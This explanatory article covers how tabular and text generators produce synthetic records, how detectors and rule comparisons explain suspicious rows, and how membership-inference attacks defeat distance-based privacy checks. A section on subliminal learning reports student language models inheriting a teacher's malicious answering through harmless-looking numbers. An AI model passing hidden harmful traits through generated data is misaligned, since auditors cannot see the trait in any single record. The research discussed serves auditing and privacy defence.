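# Explaining why a generative model produced a particular synthetic record

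## How synthetic records are made and what asking "why" can mean

Synthetic data are artificial records that a computer program produces to stand in for real ones. A hospital or bank that is not allowed to share its patient files or customer transactions can fit a model to them and release records drawn from the model instead. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) lists the United Nations, the Royal Society and the OECD among the bodies that recommend the practice, and reports that government projects in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel have begun to release census data this way. Each artificial row, file or document is a *synthetic record*, and each real record that the model learned from is a *training record*. The *generator* is the whole system that produces synthetic records, including the model, its prompt or conditions,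 and the step that draws a record at random.

Occasionally a synthetic record attracts attention because someone reading the file recognises a neighbour in it, or because a value makes no medical sense. Somebody then has to find out why the generator produced that record. The row below is an example. The row, the town and every probability attached to it here are invented.

| Age | Sex | Town | Diagnosis | Annual income |
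|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | Female | Marlbeck | Addison's disease | £38,417 |

Addison's disease is a rare failure of the adrenal glands. A small town might have only one patient with it, which makes the row conspicuous.

### How the main generators would make the row

In outline, all generators do the same job, which Challagundla, Dorodchi and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation*, define as estimating the probability distribution of the real data and then sampling from the estimate, either freely or under a condition such as "female patients only". The designs differ in how they represent the estimate, which determines the questions an investigator can later use them to answer. *Beyond Distributional Fidelity* (2026) places adversarial networks and autoencoders earliest among the neural designs for tables, and diffusion models among the more recent. Older statistical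 methods are still used, and Kapar, Koenen and Jullum (2025), in *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?*, note that generators made of decision trees often match or beat neural ones on tables with a fraction of the computation.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. One turns random numbers into rows, and the other, the critic, is trained to distinguish those rows from real ones. *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN* (Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2019) introduced CTGAN, a version for tables. CTGAN takes in a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, plus a vector that can fix one category in advance (diagnosis = Addison's disease, say), and outputs the whole row at once. For income, it outputs a cluster of incomes and a position inside that cluster, which is the distance from the cluster's mean divided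 by four standard deviations. If the cluster has a mean of £36,000 and a standard deviation of £5,000, a position of 0.12085 becomes 36,000 + 4 × 5,000 × 0.12085 = £38,417. The network does not compare this value with alternatives such as £38,418 at any step.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress each real row into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the row from that list. To generate a new row, the program feeds random numbers into the rebuilding half. In TVAE, the version that Xu and colleagues built for comparison, this half outputs a bell curve for each numerical entry and a table of probabilities for each categorical entry. The program then draws the row's values from these distributions, so the result depends on chance both in the input numbers and in the final draw.

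Diffusion models generate data by removing noise in small steps. To train TabDDPM (Kotelnikov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022), the procedure gradually corrupts real rows, adding Gaussian noise to the numbers and occasionally replacing a category with one drawn uniformly at random from the full list. A network learns to reverse this corruption. Generation starts from pure noise, where each of 500 possible diagnoses would have a 1 in 500 chance, and takes 100 or 1,000 steps. At each step, the model produces a probability distribution, and the program draws a slightly less noisy row from it. A diagnosis of Addison's disease would emerge gradually over many such draws, along with the age and the town.

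Language models write text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so a table row must first be converted to text. According to *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025), GReaT turns each training record into a sentence, shuffles the order of the fields, and fine-tunes an existing language model (trains it further) on the sentences. In *When Tables Leak*, Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) contrast this with GANs, VAEs and diffusion models, which treat the row as a unit. In a language model, each token becomes context for the next, so an early digit can affect everything generated after it. Ward, Wang and colleagues also found that popular language-model generators reproduce strings of digits from their training records. There is therefore more reason to suspect that the "417" at the end of the income was copied if a language model wrote the row than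 if a GAN did.

A user can also generate synthetic rows without fine-tuning, by pasting real rows into the prompt and asking for more like them. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) gives an example for census income data. The prompt tells the model to use its knowledge of such data, shows a block of real examples and requests exactly two new rows in a fixed format. Both the pasted rows and what the model learned in earlier training influence the new rows. The influence of the pasted rows is much easier to test, because a user can delete one and rerun the prompt without retraining the model. The choice of rows also matters. In *TabGen-ICL*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) got better synthetic rows from examples that filled gaps between the output so far and the real data than from examples chosen at random.

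A language model can also rewrite a real record. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, had three models of roughly 8 billion parameters rephrase 4.6 million notes from MIMIC, a collection of de-identified hospital data. Each output has one known source note, but it is still unclear which of its statements came from that note. In a sample of notes scored by another language model, the source supported 90% of the claims in Llama's rewrites, but the rewrites kept only 59% of the claims in the source, and only 31% for notes longer than 2,000 words. Rephrasing in chunks of about 150 words raised the share of source claims kept to 79% and lowered the share of supported claims to 87%. Some rewrites contained names and dates, although de-identification had removed these from the originals, so an investigator cannot assume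 that a surname in a rewrite belongs to the patient.

At the other extreme, *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes notes produced without any real patient files. The pipeline invents a patient, simulates a course of illness and has a language model write the notes. The published set covers 70 patients. If a note still resembled a real person's, the remaining possible explanations would be coincidence and the text used in the language model's original training.

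### Probabilities, then a draw

Two stages underlie all these designs. Training (together with the prompt, if there is one) settles how probable each possible row is. *Sampling noise*, the random numbers that a particular run happens to use, then picks one. Language models show this most plainly because they compute the probabilities openly. Ward and colleagues write the probability of a text as a product over its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

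p(text) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …

Grouping the tokens by field, the Marlbeck row might come out like this.

| Field | Value | Probability given the fields above | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 47 | 0.015 | −4.2 |
| Sex | Female | 0.52 | −0.7 |
| Town | Marlbeck | 0.004 | −5.5 |
| Diagnosis | Addison's disease | 0.0002 | −8.5 |
| Income | £38,417 | 0.00003 | −10.4 |
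| Whole row | | 1.9 × 10⁻¹³ | −29.3 |

The program chooses a diagnosis as if the possible diagnoses were laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability. If Addison's disease covers 0.7310 to 0.7312 and the program draws the random number 0.7311, it writes "Addison's disease". Had it drawn 0.7313, the row would contain the next diagnosis on the line, even with the same model, training records and prompt.

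In a GAN the order looks reversed, since the noise goes in first and the network computes a row from it. (CTGAN also adds fresh noise when it outputs categories.) The network still determines how often each row would appear over all possible noise, but that frequency can't be read directly from the network. Kapar and colleagues call such generators *implicit*, in contrast to *explicit* ones, which give a probability density for any row. VAEs and diffusion models fall somewhere between the two. Their training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability, but computing the exact value would require summing over every path through the noise that could have produced the row.

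### Why methods for classifiers do not carry over

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain models' outputs, and researchers designed most of its methods for models that classify or predict. A typical explanation is the counterfactual, a minimal change to the input that would have changed the output. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a rejected applicant who would have received the loan by asking for $16,000 less. This explanation is useful because the input has meaningful parts, the output is a single decision, and the same application always gets the same result.

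A generator may have no meaningful input. CTGAN without a condition starts from a list of random numbers. A method of *attribution*, which splits responsibility for an output among candidate causes, would assign each number a share of the responsibility for a record's diagnosis, but learning that the 37th number mattered most would not help anyone understand the diagnosis. A prompt does have meaning, but a prompt that requests "more patients like these" is the same for every row it produces, so it cannot explain why one row differs from the others.

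The next difficulty is the size of the output. Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, counts one bit for the output of a yes-or-no classifier and thousands to millions for a generated text or image. Even the small row from Marlbeck carries about 42 bits of surprise (29.3 divided by the natural logarithm of 2), and an investigator can ask about each field or each combination of fields. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty to high-dimensional, open-ended outputs. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) adds another source of difficulty, the random variables inside the model. This randomness is the most serious problem for the loan-style answer. Goethals and colleagues list four difficulties, one of which is that running the system again on an unchanged prompt may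 by itself produce the change that the explanation was supposed to account for.

Randomness also limits what any explanation can deliver. Every exact row is very improbable, including the ordinary ones, so a low probability doesn't show that something went wrong. In the table above, income contributes most to the improbability, but the income is not unusual. The most likely figure to the pound might have a probability of 0.00004, barely more than the 0.00003 for £38,417. The diagnosis is unusual, because if hypertension has a probability of 0.2 for the same woman, Addison's disease is a thousand times less likely. The generator would still produce it about twice in 10,000 rows for such women. Only the random draw explains why it appeared in this row and not in the one above, but one can sensibly ask why the rate is 2 in 10,000 instead of 0 or 20.

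There is little research on these questions. Schneider's 2024 survey of explainable generative AI found limited work on why an output has one attribute and not another. It also found little understanding of how particular training data shape an output, beyond classical tools such as influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing a training record without retraining the model. A year later, Kapar and colleagues judged that researchers had still not sufficiently studied the intersection of explainable AI and generative modelling. They worked around the problem by training a classifier to tell real rows from synthetic ones and then explaining the classifier. This let them use familiar methods, but they acknowledged that the explanations do not apply to the generator itself. In 2026, Goethals and colleagues wrote that they believed they were the first to apply counterfactual explanations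 to whole generated texts.

### Dividing the question by cause

Before anyone can answer "why this record?", two blanks need filling: which cause is under suspicion, and which quantity it may have changed.

Schneider imagines the first as a forensic question about whether the fault lay with the training, the data or the model, and if with the data, whose data. The survey sorts methods by whether they draw on the model, optimisation, training data or prompt. A slightly different division is more useful for a single synthetic record, because all of the generator's outputs share the same model design and training procedure, which therefore seldom explain how one record differs from another. The possible sources are then the training records, the prompt or conditions, the dependence between fields, and the sampling noise.

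Suppose the training records include a real woman from Marlbeck with Addison's disease. Removing her record and retraining the model might lower the probability of the diagnosis in rows like this one from 0.0002 to 0.00005. That would be good evidence that her record influenced this row.

The condition may make such a question pointless, though. Operators often request extra records of a rare group to balance a dataset, which Ganev and De Cristofaro describe as a selling point of current products. If the operator requested patients with Addison's disease, the diagnosis needs no further explanation, and the town is the interesting field.

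Dependence between fields is easy to misread. The generator might give the diagnosis a probability of 0.0001 for 47-year-old women in general and 0.0002 for those in Marlbeck. "Because of the town" is then a fair description of what the generator computed, but it doesn't mean that living in Marlbeck causes the disease. It is also compatible with an explanation that cites the training records, since the model learned the dependence from them, quite possibly from one woman's record.

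Sampling noise accounts for the rest, but it isn't a fixed amount that can be subtracted. If the woman's record is removed from training, the stretch for Addison's disease on the line of diagnoses shrinks to 0.7310–0.73105, and the diagnoses after it move up to fill the gap. The draw of 0.7311 then lands outside the stretch, and the row loses its diagnosis. A draw of 0.73102 would have landed inside with or without her record. Her record quadrupled the probability of the diagnosis regardless of the draw, but whether *this* row depended on her record depends on which number was drawn. Three quarters of the draws that produce the diagnosis with her record in training would not produce it without her record.

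### Dividing the question by target quantity

The number that an explanation accounts for is its *target quantity*. For questions about training records, the natural choice is the synthetic record's log-probability. In the example, removing the woman's record lowers it by ln 4, or about 1.4, from −29.3 to −30.7. Both figures correspond to tiny probabilities, and only the difference between them is informative. However, the log-probability covers every field equally, including the last digits of the income, which may not interest anyone. It also isn't always available. It can be computed exactly for a language model and bounded for a diffusion model, but a GAN provides neither an exact value nor a bound.

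Often the puzzle concerns one field given the others, such as the probability of Addison's disease for a woman of 47 in Marlbeck who earns £38,417. The 0.0002 in the table is close to this but leaves out the income, which the model wrote afterwards. To include it, one scores the complete row with each possible diagnosis in turn and takes the share that belongs to Addison's disease. If that income has a probability of 0.00003 given Addison's disease and 0.00002 on average given anything else, the answer is

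(0.0002 × 0.00003) / (0.0002 × 0.00003 + 0.9998 × 0.00002) ≈ 0.0003.

If a model was trained with the fields in shuffled order, as GReaT is, the user can simply put the diagnosis last.

For documents, and for generators that don't reveal probabilities, the practical target is the probability that the output has some property. Goethals and colleagues run the prompt repeatedly, use a separate classifier to judge each output for political leaning, toxicity or sentiment, and treat the generator and classifier as one system with a single score. For patient data, the property could be "combines a rare disease with a small town". If 14 of 200 generated rows have it, the estimate is 7%, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. The method needs only output from the generator, but it may need a lot. A property with a probability of 0.0002 appears on average once in 5,000 rows, so collecting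 a hundred instances takes about half a million rows. The classifier's mistakes also affect the result, and Goethals and colleagues note that the approach assumes a good enough classifier exists.

### What each level of access allows

What an investigator can find out depends on what they have access to. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, early commercial systems, from about 2018 to 2022, generated one dataset and then discarded the model, while newer products keep the model and let customers query it. Someone who inherits an older file may have nothing else, a situation Ward and colleagues call "no-box". *Black-box access* means seeing outputs, and perhaps sending inputs, without seeing the weights, which are the learned numbers inside the model. Definitions of "white-box" vary. Ganev and De Cristofaro use it to cover the model's parameters and architecture, while Schneider also includes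 the training data and procedure. This difference matters a good deal here, so the table lists the components separately.

| What the investigator holds | Questions within reach | Questions out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The released synthetic records | Is this record unusual within the release? Does it closely resemble a real record already in hand? | How probable was it? Would it change with the prompt? |
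| The released records, the training records and some holdout records (real ones kept from the generator) | Does it look artificial beside real data? Is it closer to a training record than chance would make it? | What would the generator have produced without that training record? |
| Queries that return records | How often does a property appear, and how does the rate respond to the prompt or condition? | The probability of an exact row, unless it is common |
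| Queries that also return probabilities | What is the record's log-probability? How likely is one field given the others? | Which training record is responsible? |
| The weights and the sampling code, without training records | What would the same random numbers have produced after a change of condition or field? | Which training record is responsible? |
| The training records and the type of model, without weights | Which training records probably mattered, judging by a substitute model? | Whether the original model behaves like the substitute |
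| Weights, training records and training procedure | All of the above, and the effect of removing a record and retraining | Why the random numbers fell as they did |

The rows of the table are not cumulative. A hospital can hold every training record but no longer have the generator, while anyone who downloads an open model has the weights but usually none of the training data. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) regard missing data as the more serious gap. They look for ways to work without the weights, but without the training records there is no list of candidates to score. The task then becomes membership inference, which means deciding from a model or its output whether a given record was in the training data.

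Programs generate the random numbers used in sampling from a starting value called the seed. An operator who stores the seed with the prompt, the settings and the exact version of the model can usually reproduce a record draw for draw years later. If nobody kept the seed, an investigator can at most work out which random numbers would have been consistent with the record.

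## Finding the fields that make a record look artificial

An investigator who has only the synthetic records and a sample of real ones can still find which fields make a suspicious record look artificial. The simplest check is to look up whether each pair of values in the record also occurs together in a real one. Escudié, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets*, counted the pairs that never do, which they called "invented", for seven generators on data that included a million German cancer cases. On average, any two fields held an invented pair in 0.01% of PrivSyn's records and 4% of PGM's, although both generators work from counts of how often values occur together.

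The same team wrote rules that a cancer record must obey. The three-digit diagnosis code must be the start of the full code, cancers of the genital organs must match the patient's sex, and the age must lie within the range seen for that cancer. A record that breaks the code or sex rule is plainly wrong. An invented pair is weaker evidence, because the combination may be real but too rare to appear in the sample. A lookup would flag Marlbeck with Addison's disease if the town's one patient was not in the sample. It would also miss real combinations that the generator produces far too often.

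### Training a detector

Kapar and colleagues look for those combinations with a detector, a classifier trained on equal numbers of real and synthetic rows. For any row x, it outputs C(x), the estimated probability that the row is real. An ideal detector would give

C(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_synthetic(x)),

so a score of 0.10 means that rows like this one are nine times as common in the synthetic data as in the real data. A row can therefore be strange without looking artificial. Suppose the generator gives Addison's disease to 2 in 10,000 women like the one in the Marlbeck row. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and nothing else differs, the ideal score is 1/(1 + 2), or about 0.33. If the true rate is also 2 in 10,000, the score is 0.5 and there is nothing to explain.

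The detector is XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Across six generators and eleven datasets, it distinguished real from synthetic rows better than logistic regression or a random forest did. The main example is Adult, a table of US census data covering 47,876 people and 14 fields. They made ten synthetic copies of it with TabSyn, a diffusion model, and trained a detector on each. They also ran CTGAN on Nursery, a table of 12,958 rows and nine categorical fields, where the detector was right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

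*Permutation importance* shows which fields a detector relies on across the whole file. The investigator shuffles one column among the rows and measures how much the detector's error grows. In Adult, the most important fields were age, weekly working hours, education level and the census weight, which is the number of people a row represents. Shuffling breaks a field's links to the other fields, so high importance may mean the field has the wrong distribution or that it combines wrongly with another field.

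Effect plots help separate these two faults. To draw one, the investigator varies a single field across its range, keeps the rest of each row fixed and plots the average C. Education in Adult is a whole-number code, but TabSyn also produced fractions, and the curve dips between the whole numbers. Among occupations, protective services scored close to 1 because TabSyn generated too few such workers. "Unknown" was equally common in the real and synthetic data but still scored close to 0, which suggests that TabSyn combined it with the wrong values elsewhere in the row.

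### Splitting one record's score among its fields

To explain the score of a single record, Kapar and colleagues use *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Take a synthetic row that describes a surgeon aged 12, with these invented scores:

| Fields known | C |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| Age only | 0.40 |
| Occupation only | 0.45 |
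| Both | 0.10 |

How much age lowers the score depends on whether it is added before or after occupation. Adding age first lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.40, a change of −0.10. Adding it after occupation lowers the score from 0.45 to 0.10, a change of −0.35. The Shapley value for age is the average of these two changes, −0.225. For occupation, the changes are −0.05 when it is added first and −0.30 when it is added second, which average −0.175. The two Shapley values add up to −0.40, the total change from 0.50 to 0.10.

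The main fault in the row is the combination of age and occupation, not age alone. On its own, age accounts for −0.10 and occupation for −0.05. The remaining −0.25 arises only when the two occur together. The Shapley calculation splits this amount equally between them, so the two Shapley values alone don't reveal the interaction. An extended version of the method reports such interactions separately.

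With p fields, the value for field j is

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every set of the other fields and v(S) is the expected score when only the fields in S are known. With 14 fields there are 16,384 sets to score, and Kapar and colleagues approximated the sum with 2,000.

The result also depends on how the program fills in the fields that are not treated as known. To score age alone, for example, it must fill in the occupation. The *marginal* method draws occupations from the whole table, so it scores many implausible combinations, such as a 12-year-old lorry driver, and attributes their implausibility to age. The *conditional* method draws only occupations that occur at the given age, which is more realistic but harder to estimate.

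The choice of method changed the explanation of one TabSyn record, a girl of 17 with schooling only to the seventh or eighth grade. Her score was 0.0364, which for an ideal detector would mean that such rows are about 26 times as common in the synthetic data as in the real data. The marginal method attributed most of this score to her age, while the conditional method divided it almost evenly between age and education. Kapar and colleagues prefer the conditional answer, and the real data support it. Only 0.7% of real 17-year-olds have that education level, and the average age of people with it is 49. When Kapar and colleagues calculated interactions separately, her education by itself made the row look slightly more real, but its combination with her age made the row look artificial.

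Ranking the fields across the whole file can't replace this step. The detector gave a real, self-employed 47-year-old man a score of 0.94, mainly because of his capital gains, a field that had mattered little overall. TabSyn evidently generated too few records like his.

### The smallest change that passes

A counterfactual explanation of the detector is a small edit that raises its score for a synthetic record above 0.5. The edit is made to the finished record, so it doesn't show what the generator would have produced from a different prompt. Kapar and colleagues found four such edits for the 17-year-old's record by sampling 500,000 candidates.

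| Version | Age | Education code | Occupation | Weekly hours | Census weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic row | 17 | 4 | Other service | 10 | 261,872.28 |
| Edit 1 | 17 | 8 | Other service | 10 | 215,990 |
| Edit 2 | 18 | 7 | Other service | 10 | 191,784 |
| Edit 3 | 17 | 7 | Clerical | 10 | 206,066 |
| Edit 4 | 22 | 4 | Other service | 25 | 213,700 |

The first three edits and the Shapley values both indicate that she has too little schooling for her age. The fourth edit leaves her schooling unchanged and makes her older, with longer working hours. There is no single correct repair, so reporting only one would give a false impression of certainty.

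All four edits also change the census weight. Kapar and colleagues suggest that the weight has to change when other fields do. Another possibility is that the detector was partly reacting to the number format, since the synthetic weight in the table has decimals and all the replacements are whole numbers. Kapar and colleagues themselves warn that a detector can pick up differences in numerical precision that make no practical difference to anyone using the data.

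### False reasons and missing ones

An overfitted detector gives worse explanations. If the suspicious row was in the detector's training data, the detector may have memorised it as synthetic, and the Shapley values will then point to whatever identifies the row. For the Marlbeck row, this might be the income of £38,417, even though that amount is ordinary. The remedy is to keep the row out of the training data and check the detector's accuracy on other unseen rows.

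Low accuracy is ambiguous too, because it can mean good synthetic data or a poor detector. In *Characterization of Synthetic Health Data Using Rule-Based Artificial Intelligence Models*, Lenatti, Paglialonga and colleagues made 15 synthetic versions of 156 hearing-test records. Detector accuracy ranged from 48% to 91%, and was 48–51% for four of the versions. With so few real records to learn from, a detector could easily miss faults in those four.

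Even a good detector only locates the defect, without identifying its cause. TabSyn may have paired the girl's age and schooling wrongly because its training data contained few teenagers, because it blurs the relationship between the two fields, or for some other reason. The detector uses only the finished records, so its score would be the same in each case.

A record with no visible defect gets no explanation. If the Marlbeck row were an exact copy of a real woman's file, its fields would all fit together and the row would pass. A good score is therefore no evidence that a record is safe to release. Checking that requires a separate comparison with the real records.

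### Comparing the rules in real and synthetic data

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Synth*, compare relationships between fields directly. They first fit the real data with a list of at most 20 if-then rules, each of which adds to or subtracts from a prediction. They then continue training the list on the synthetic data and see which rules survive. The learning method favours a new rule only if it captures something that reweighting the existing rules could not.

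In their California housing example, the rules predict a district's median house value, and the weights below are in hundreds of thousands of dollars. The synthetic data come from REaLTabFormer, a generator based on a language model.

| Outcome | Condition | Weight, real data | Weight, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Greater Los Angeles, households of at most 3.9 people on average | +0.38 | +0.39 |
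| Weakened | Median income of at least $61,840, at least 3.8 rooms per home | +0.93 | +0.75 |
| Removed | Median income of at most $39,860, households of at least 2.1 people | −0.31 | none |
| Invented | Houses at least 52 years old, median income of at least $27,196, population of at most 2,737 | none | +0.70 |

Fifteen of the 20 original rules kept the same conditions, and five new rules replaced the others. This comparison somewhat overstates the change, because the removed rule lowers the value of poorer districts and one of the new rules does much the same with a slightly different income limit.

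HARMONIC, another generator based on a language model, did much worse. Yang and colleagues measure similarity as the number of shared rules divided by the number of distinct rules across both lists. REaLTabFormer scored 0.60 and HARMONIC scored 0.053, or two shared rules out of 38. Three rules from the real data raise the predicted value of districts in southern California, while a rule from the HARMONIC data lowers it for many of the same districts. That rule alone is weak evidence of a reversal, because a district's prediction is the sum of all the rules that apply to it, and the real data also produced a rule that lowers values in part of the south. A map of the summed predictions confirms the reversal, with mostly lower values than the original below 34 degrees latitude.

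Yang and colleagues report that, on real California districts held out for testing, the rules learned from HARMONIC data had a loss 0.765 higher than the original rules, compared with 0.041 for REaLTabFormer. This makes it hard to accept their judgment that HARMONIC preserved predictive usefulness.

Similar rules do not guarantee realistic values either. On the Buddy dataset, the generator GReaT had the highest rule similarity of all, 0.82, but the values in its columns were far from the real ones. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far values would have to move to match the real distribution, averaged 2,189 for GReaT and 0.04 for REaLTabFormer. On three of the six datasets, no generator scored above 0.18 for rule similarity. Some of the difference between the real and synthetic rules may come from the rule learner, so it makes sense to run the same comparison on two halves of the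 real data first.

For a single suspicious row, the investigator can check which of the invented rules apply to it. This check covers only relationships that involve the field the rules predict. For example, an invented link between Marlbeck and Addison's disease would show up if the rules predicted the diagnosis, but probably not if they predicted income.

### Traits that no field shows

Research on *subliminal learning* shows that data written by a model can carry one of the model's traits even when every entry looks harmless. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes the original experiments by Alex Cloud and colleagues, since published in Nature. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers then named the owl as its favourite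 animal. Other students gave more dangerous answers after training on numbers from a teacher that gave malicious answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the teacher's sequences are, on average, more probable with the owl instruction than without it. Suppose one number has a probability of 0.012 with the instruction and 0.010 without it. That difference is too small to connect a single sequence to owls, but a student trains on thousands of sequences. Because the trait is spread across the whole collection, searching one record for the field responsible will not find it.

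Some researchers have questioned how general the effect is. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from an instructed teacher in only one of four models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed the effect to low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In their tests the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually faded when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing.

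Feng and colleagues have since shown that the effect does not depend on low-rank adaptation. With 25,800 examples from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student named the cat 87% of the time after the most restricted form of low-rank training and 3% of the time after full training. With 500,000 examples, full training also transferred the preference strongly.

Skills can pass this way too, not only favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% in a variant that adapted only the model's attention layers. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same questions scored 26.6%, so the questions themselves are unlikely to have taught the skill.

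These experiments used number sequences and ordinary text, and most paired a teacher and student built from the same base model. They don't show how strongly a table of synthetic patients would pass on a trait. Feng and colleagues recommend that anyone auditing synthetic data consider how the recipient will train on it, because the same file can have almost no effect under one training method and a strong effect under another.

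## Testing whether a real person's record lies behind a match

To check whether the Marlbeck row copies a real patient, an investigator has to compare it with the real records. Suppose, to continue the invented example, that the training records include a woman of 51 from Marlbeck with Addison's disease and an income of £44,000. Even such an alarming resemblance doesn't prove copying, because a good generator produces rows that resemble real people, including people whose records it never had. The investigator also has to determine whether the row would have resembled her just as closely if her record had been left out of training.

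### Distance to the closest record

Most checks begin with a search for the nearest real record. For a synthetic record s and a set of training records T, the *distance to closest record* (DCR) is

DCR(s) = min dist(s, x), taken over all x in T.

According to *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025), the distance between two table rows is typically the Euclidean distance over the numerical fields plus one point for each categorical field that differs. If the investigator divides ages by 80 and incomes by £100,000 to put them on a similar scale, the Marlbeck row is √(0.050² + 0.056²) ≈ 0.075 from the real woman's record. A woman of 47 from Marlbeck who has hypertension and earns £38,000 is much further away, at about 1.004, because the different diagnosis adds a full point.

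Whether 0.075 is suspiciously close depends on how close a new record from the same population would be expected to come. Platzer and Reutterer (2021), in *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data*, proposed testing this with holdout records. They randomly split the real records into two equal halves, train the generator on one half, and count the share of synthetic records that are closer to a training record than to any holdout record. If the generator learned only general patterns, that share should be close to 50%. Of the seven generators they tested on four datasets, only synthpop produced records that were systematically too close to its training half.

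The same reasoning applies to exact copies. Platzer and Reutterer point out that real tables contain duplicates, so a faithful synthetic table should match some real rows exactly. Deleting those matches before release weakens privacy, because anyone who can generate a large enough file could then spot a plausible row that never appears and conclude that it belongs to a real person in the training data.

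The comparison is almost useless for a single record, because a generator that copied nobody would still produce a record closer to the training half about half the time. The Marlbeck row may be 0.075 from a training record and 1.004 from the nearest holdout record only because the town's one Addison's patient happened to fall in the training half. The holdout records become informative only when the investigator counts how often each half is closer across many matches.

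Commercial products often reduce the comparison to a pass or fail for the whole file. Yao and colleagues describe the usual version, which compares the 5th percentile of distances to the training records. If that percentile is 0.31 for the synthetic records and 0.29 for the holdout records, the synthetic file passes because it is no closer to the training records than fresh real data would be.

### Files that pass the distance test and still leak

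Yao and colleagues checked these verdicts against membership inference. *SoK* (2026), a study of reconstruction attacks on synthetic tables, describes how membership inference attacks generally work. The attacker scores a candidate record and concludes that it was in the training data if the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest score is the negative distance from the candidate to the nearest synthetic record.

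Yao and colleagues used a far more elaborate attack on older types of generator. For each target record, the attacker trains 1,000 generators on similar data, half with the target record and half without it, and has each produce a synthetic file. The attacker then counts how many rows in each file agree with the target on random subsets of fields, and trains a classifier to tell from these counts whether the target was in the training data. The result is an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the attack scores a file made with the record higher than one made without it, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

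Yao and colleagues generated more than 10,000 synthetic datasets from three generators and three sources of real data, and attacked 100 unusual records in each of the nine combinations. In seven combinations, every synthetic dataset passed the distance test and two related tests. The worst combination was UK census data with BayNet, a generator that models dependence between fields as a network, where 12% of the datasets failed at least one of the three tests. The attack still reached an AUC above 0.8 for some records, and in most combinations it exceeded 0.6 for a substantial share of them. It worked equally well when the datasets that had failed were excluded.

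The choice of unusual records doesn't fully account for the result. Yao and colleagues also attacked all 1,000 training records in one combination, BayNet on the Adult census table, using only datasets that had passed. The attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 on 200 records and at least 0.8 on 54 of those.

The most vulnerable record shows how this can happen. It belonged to the only person in Adult whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". That value appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets when CTGAN was trained on the record and in none when it wasn't. The attack had an AUC of 0.94, but searching for that one value would have done about as well, since those rates correspond to an AUC of 0.96.

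Distance missed this because it gives every field similar weight. Adult has nine categorical fields. A synthetic row with the Dutch value could differ from the real person in six of the other eight and lie at least six points away, while an ordinary synthetic row might match some American on every category. The synthetic rows that contained the value were not the closest to the real person's record. Using the 5th percentile makes the problem worse, because it depends on the closest rows in the file and barely changes when one distant row reveals something about a real person.

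The Marlbeck woman could be exposed in the same way. If hers is the only case of Addison's disease in the training table and the generator takes its list of diagnoses from that table, any synthetic row with the diagnosis reveals that she was in the table, even if the row describes a 20-year-old man from another town.

Newer generators are no safer on this evidence. Yao and colleagues trained ten models each of TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM, a diffusion model for linked tables, and all twenty synthetic datasets passed the distance test. An attack that used only the synthetic data still identified more than 5% of the tested members in most of the datasets without wrongly flagging any of the 200 non-members it was tried on. (No false alarms in 200 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.)

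Distance sometimes tracks the risk. Zamanlooy, Bassak and colleagues (2026), in *On Privacy in Data-Space Tabular Diffusion Models*, varied how they trained two diffusion models on bank transactions and hospital records. With ClavaDDPM, longer training made attacks more successful and brought the synthetic data closer to the training records, while larger training sets had the opposite effects. With TabDiff, the distance measure stayed near its ideal value while attack success changed greatly. For both models, the measure also failed to track attack success when the operator generated more rows from the same trained model. Each extra row comes from the same distribution, so the share that lies close to training records stays the same, but the attacker has more rows to learn from.

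Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, are more favourable to simple metrics. They deliberately put real records into synthetic files, overfitted generators and varied the strength of privacy protection, and most of the metrics they tested changed as expected. These findings are compatible with those of Yao and colleagues. A distance search finds copied rows, so a failed test is a good reason to stop a release, but a pass is little evidence that a person with one rare value is protected.

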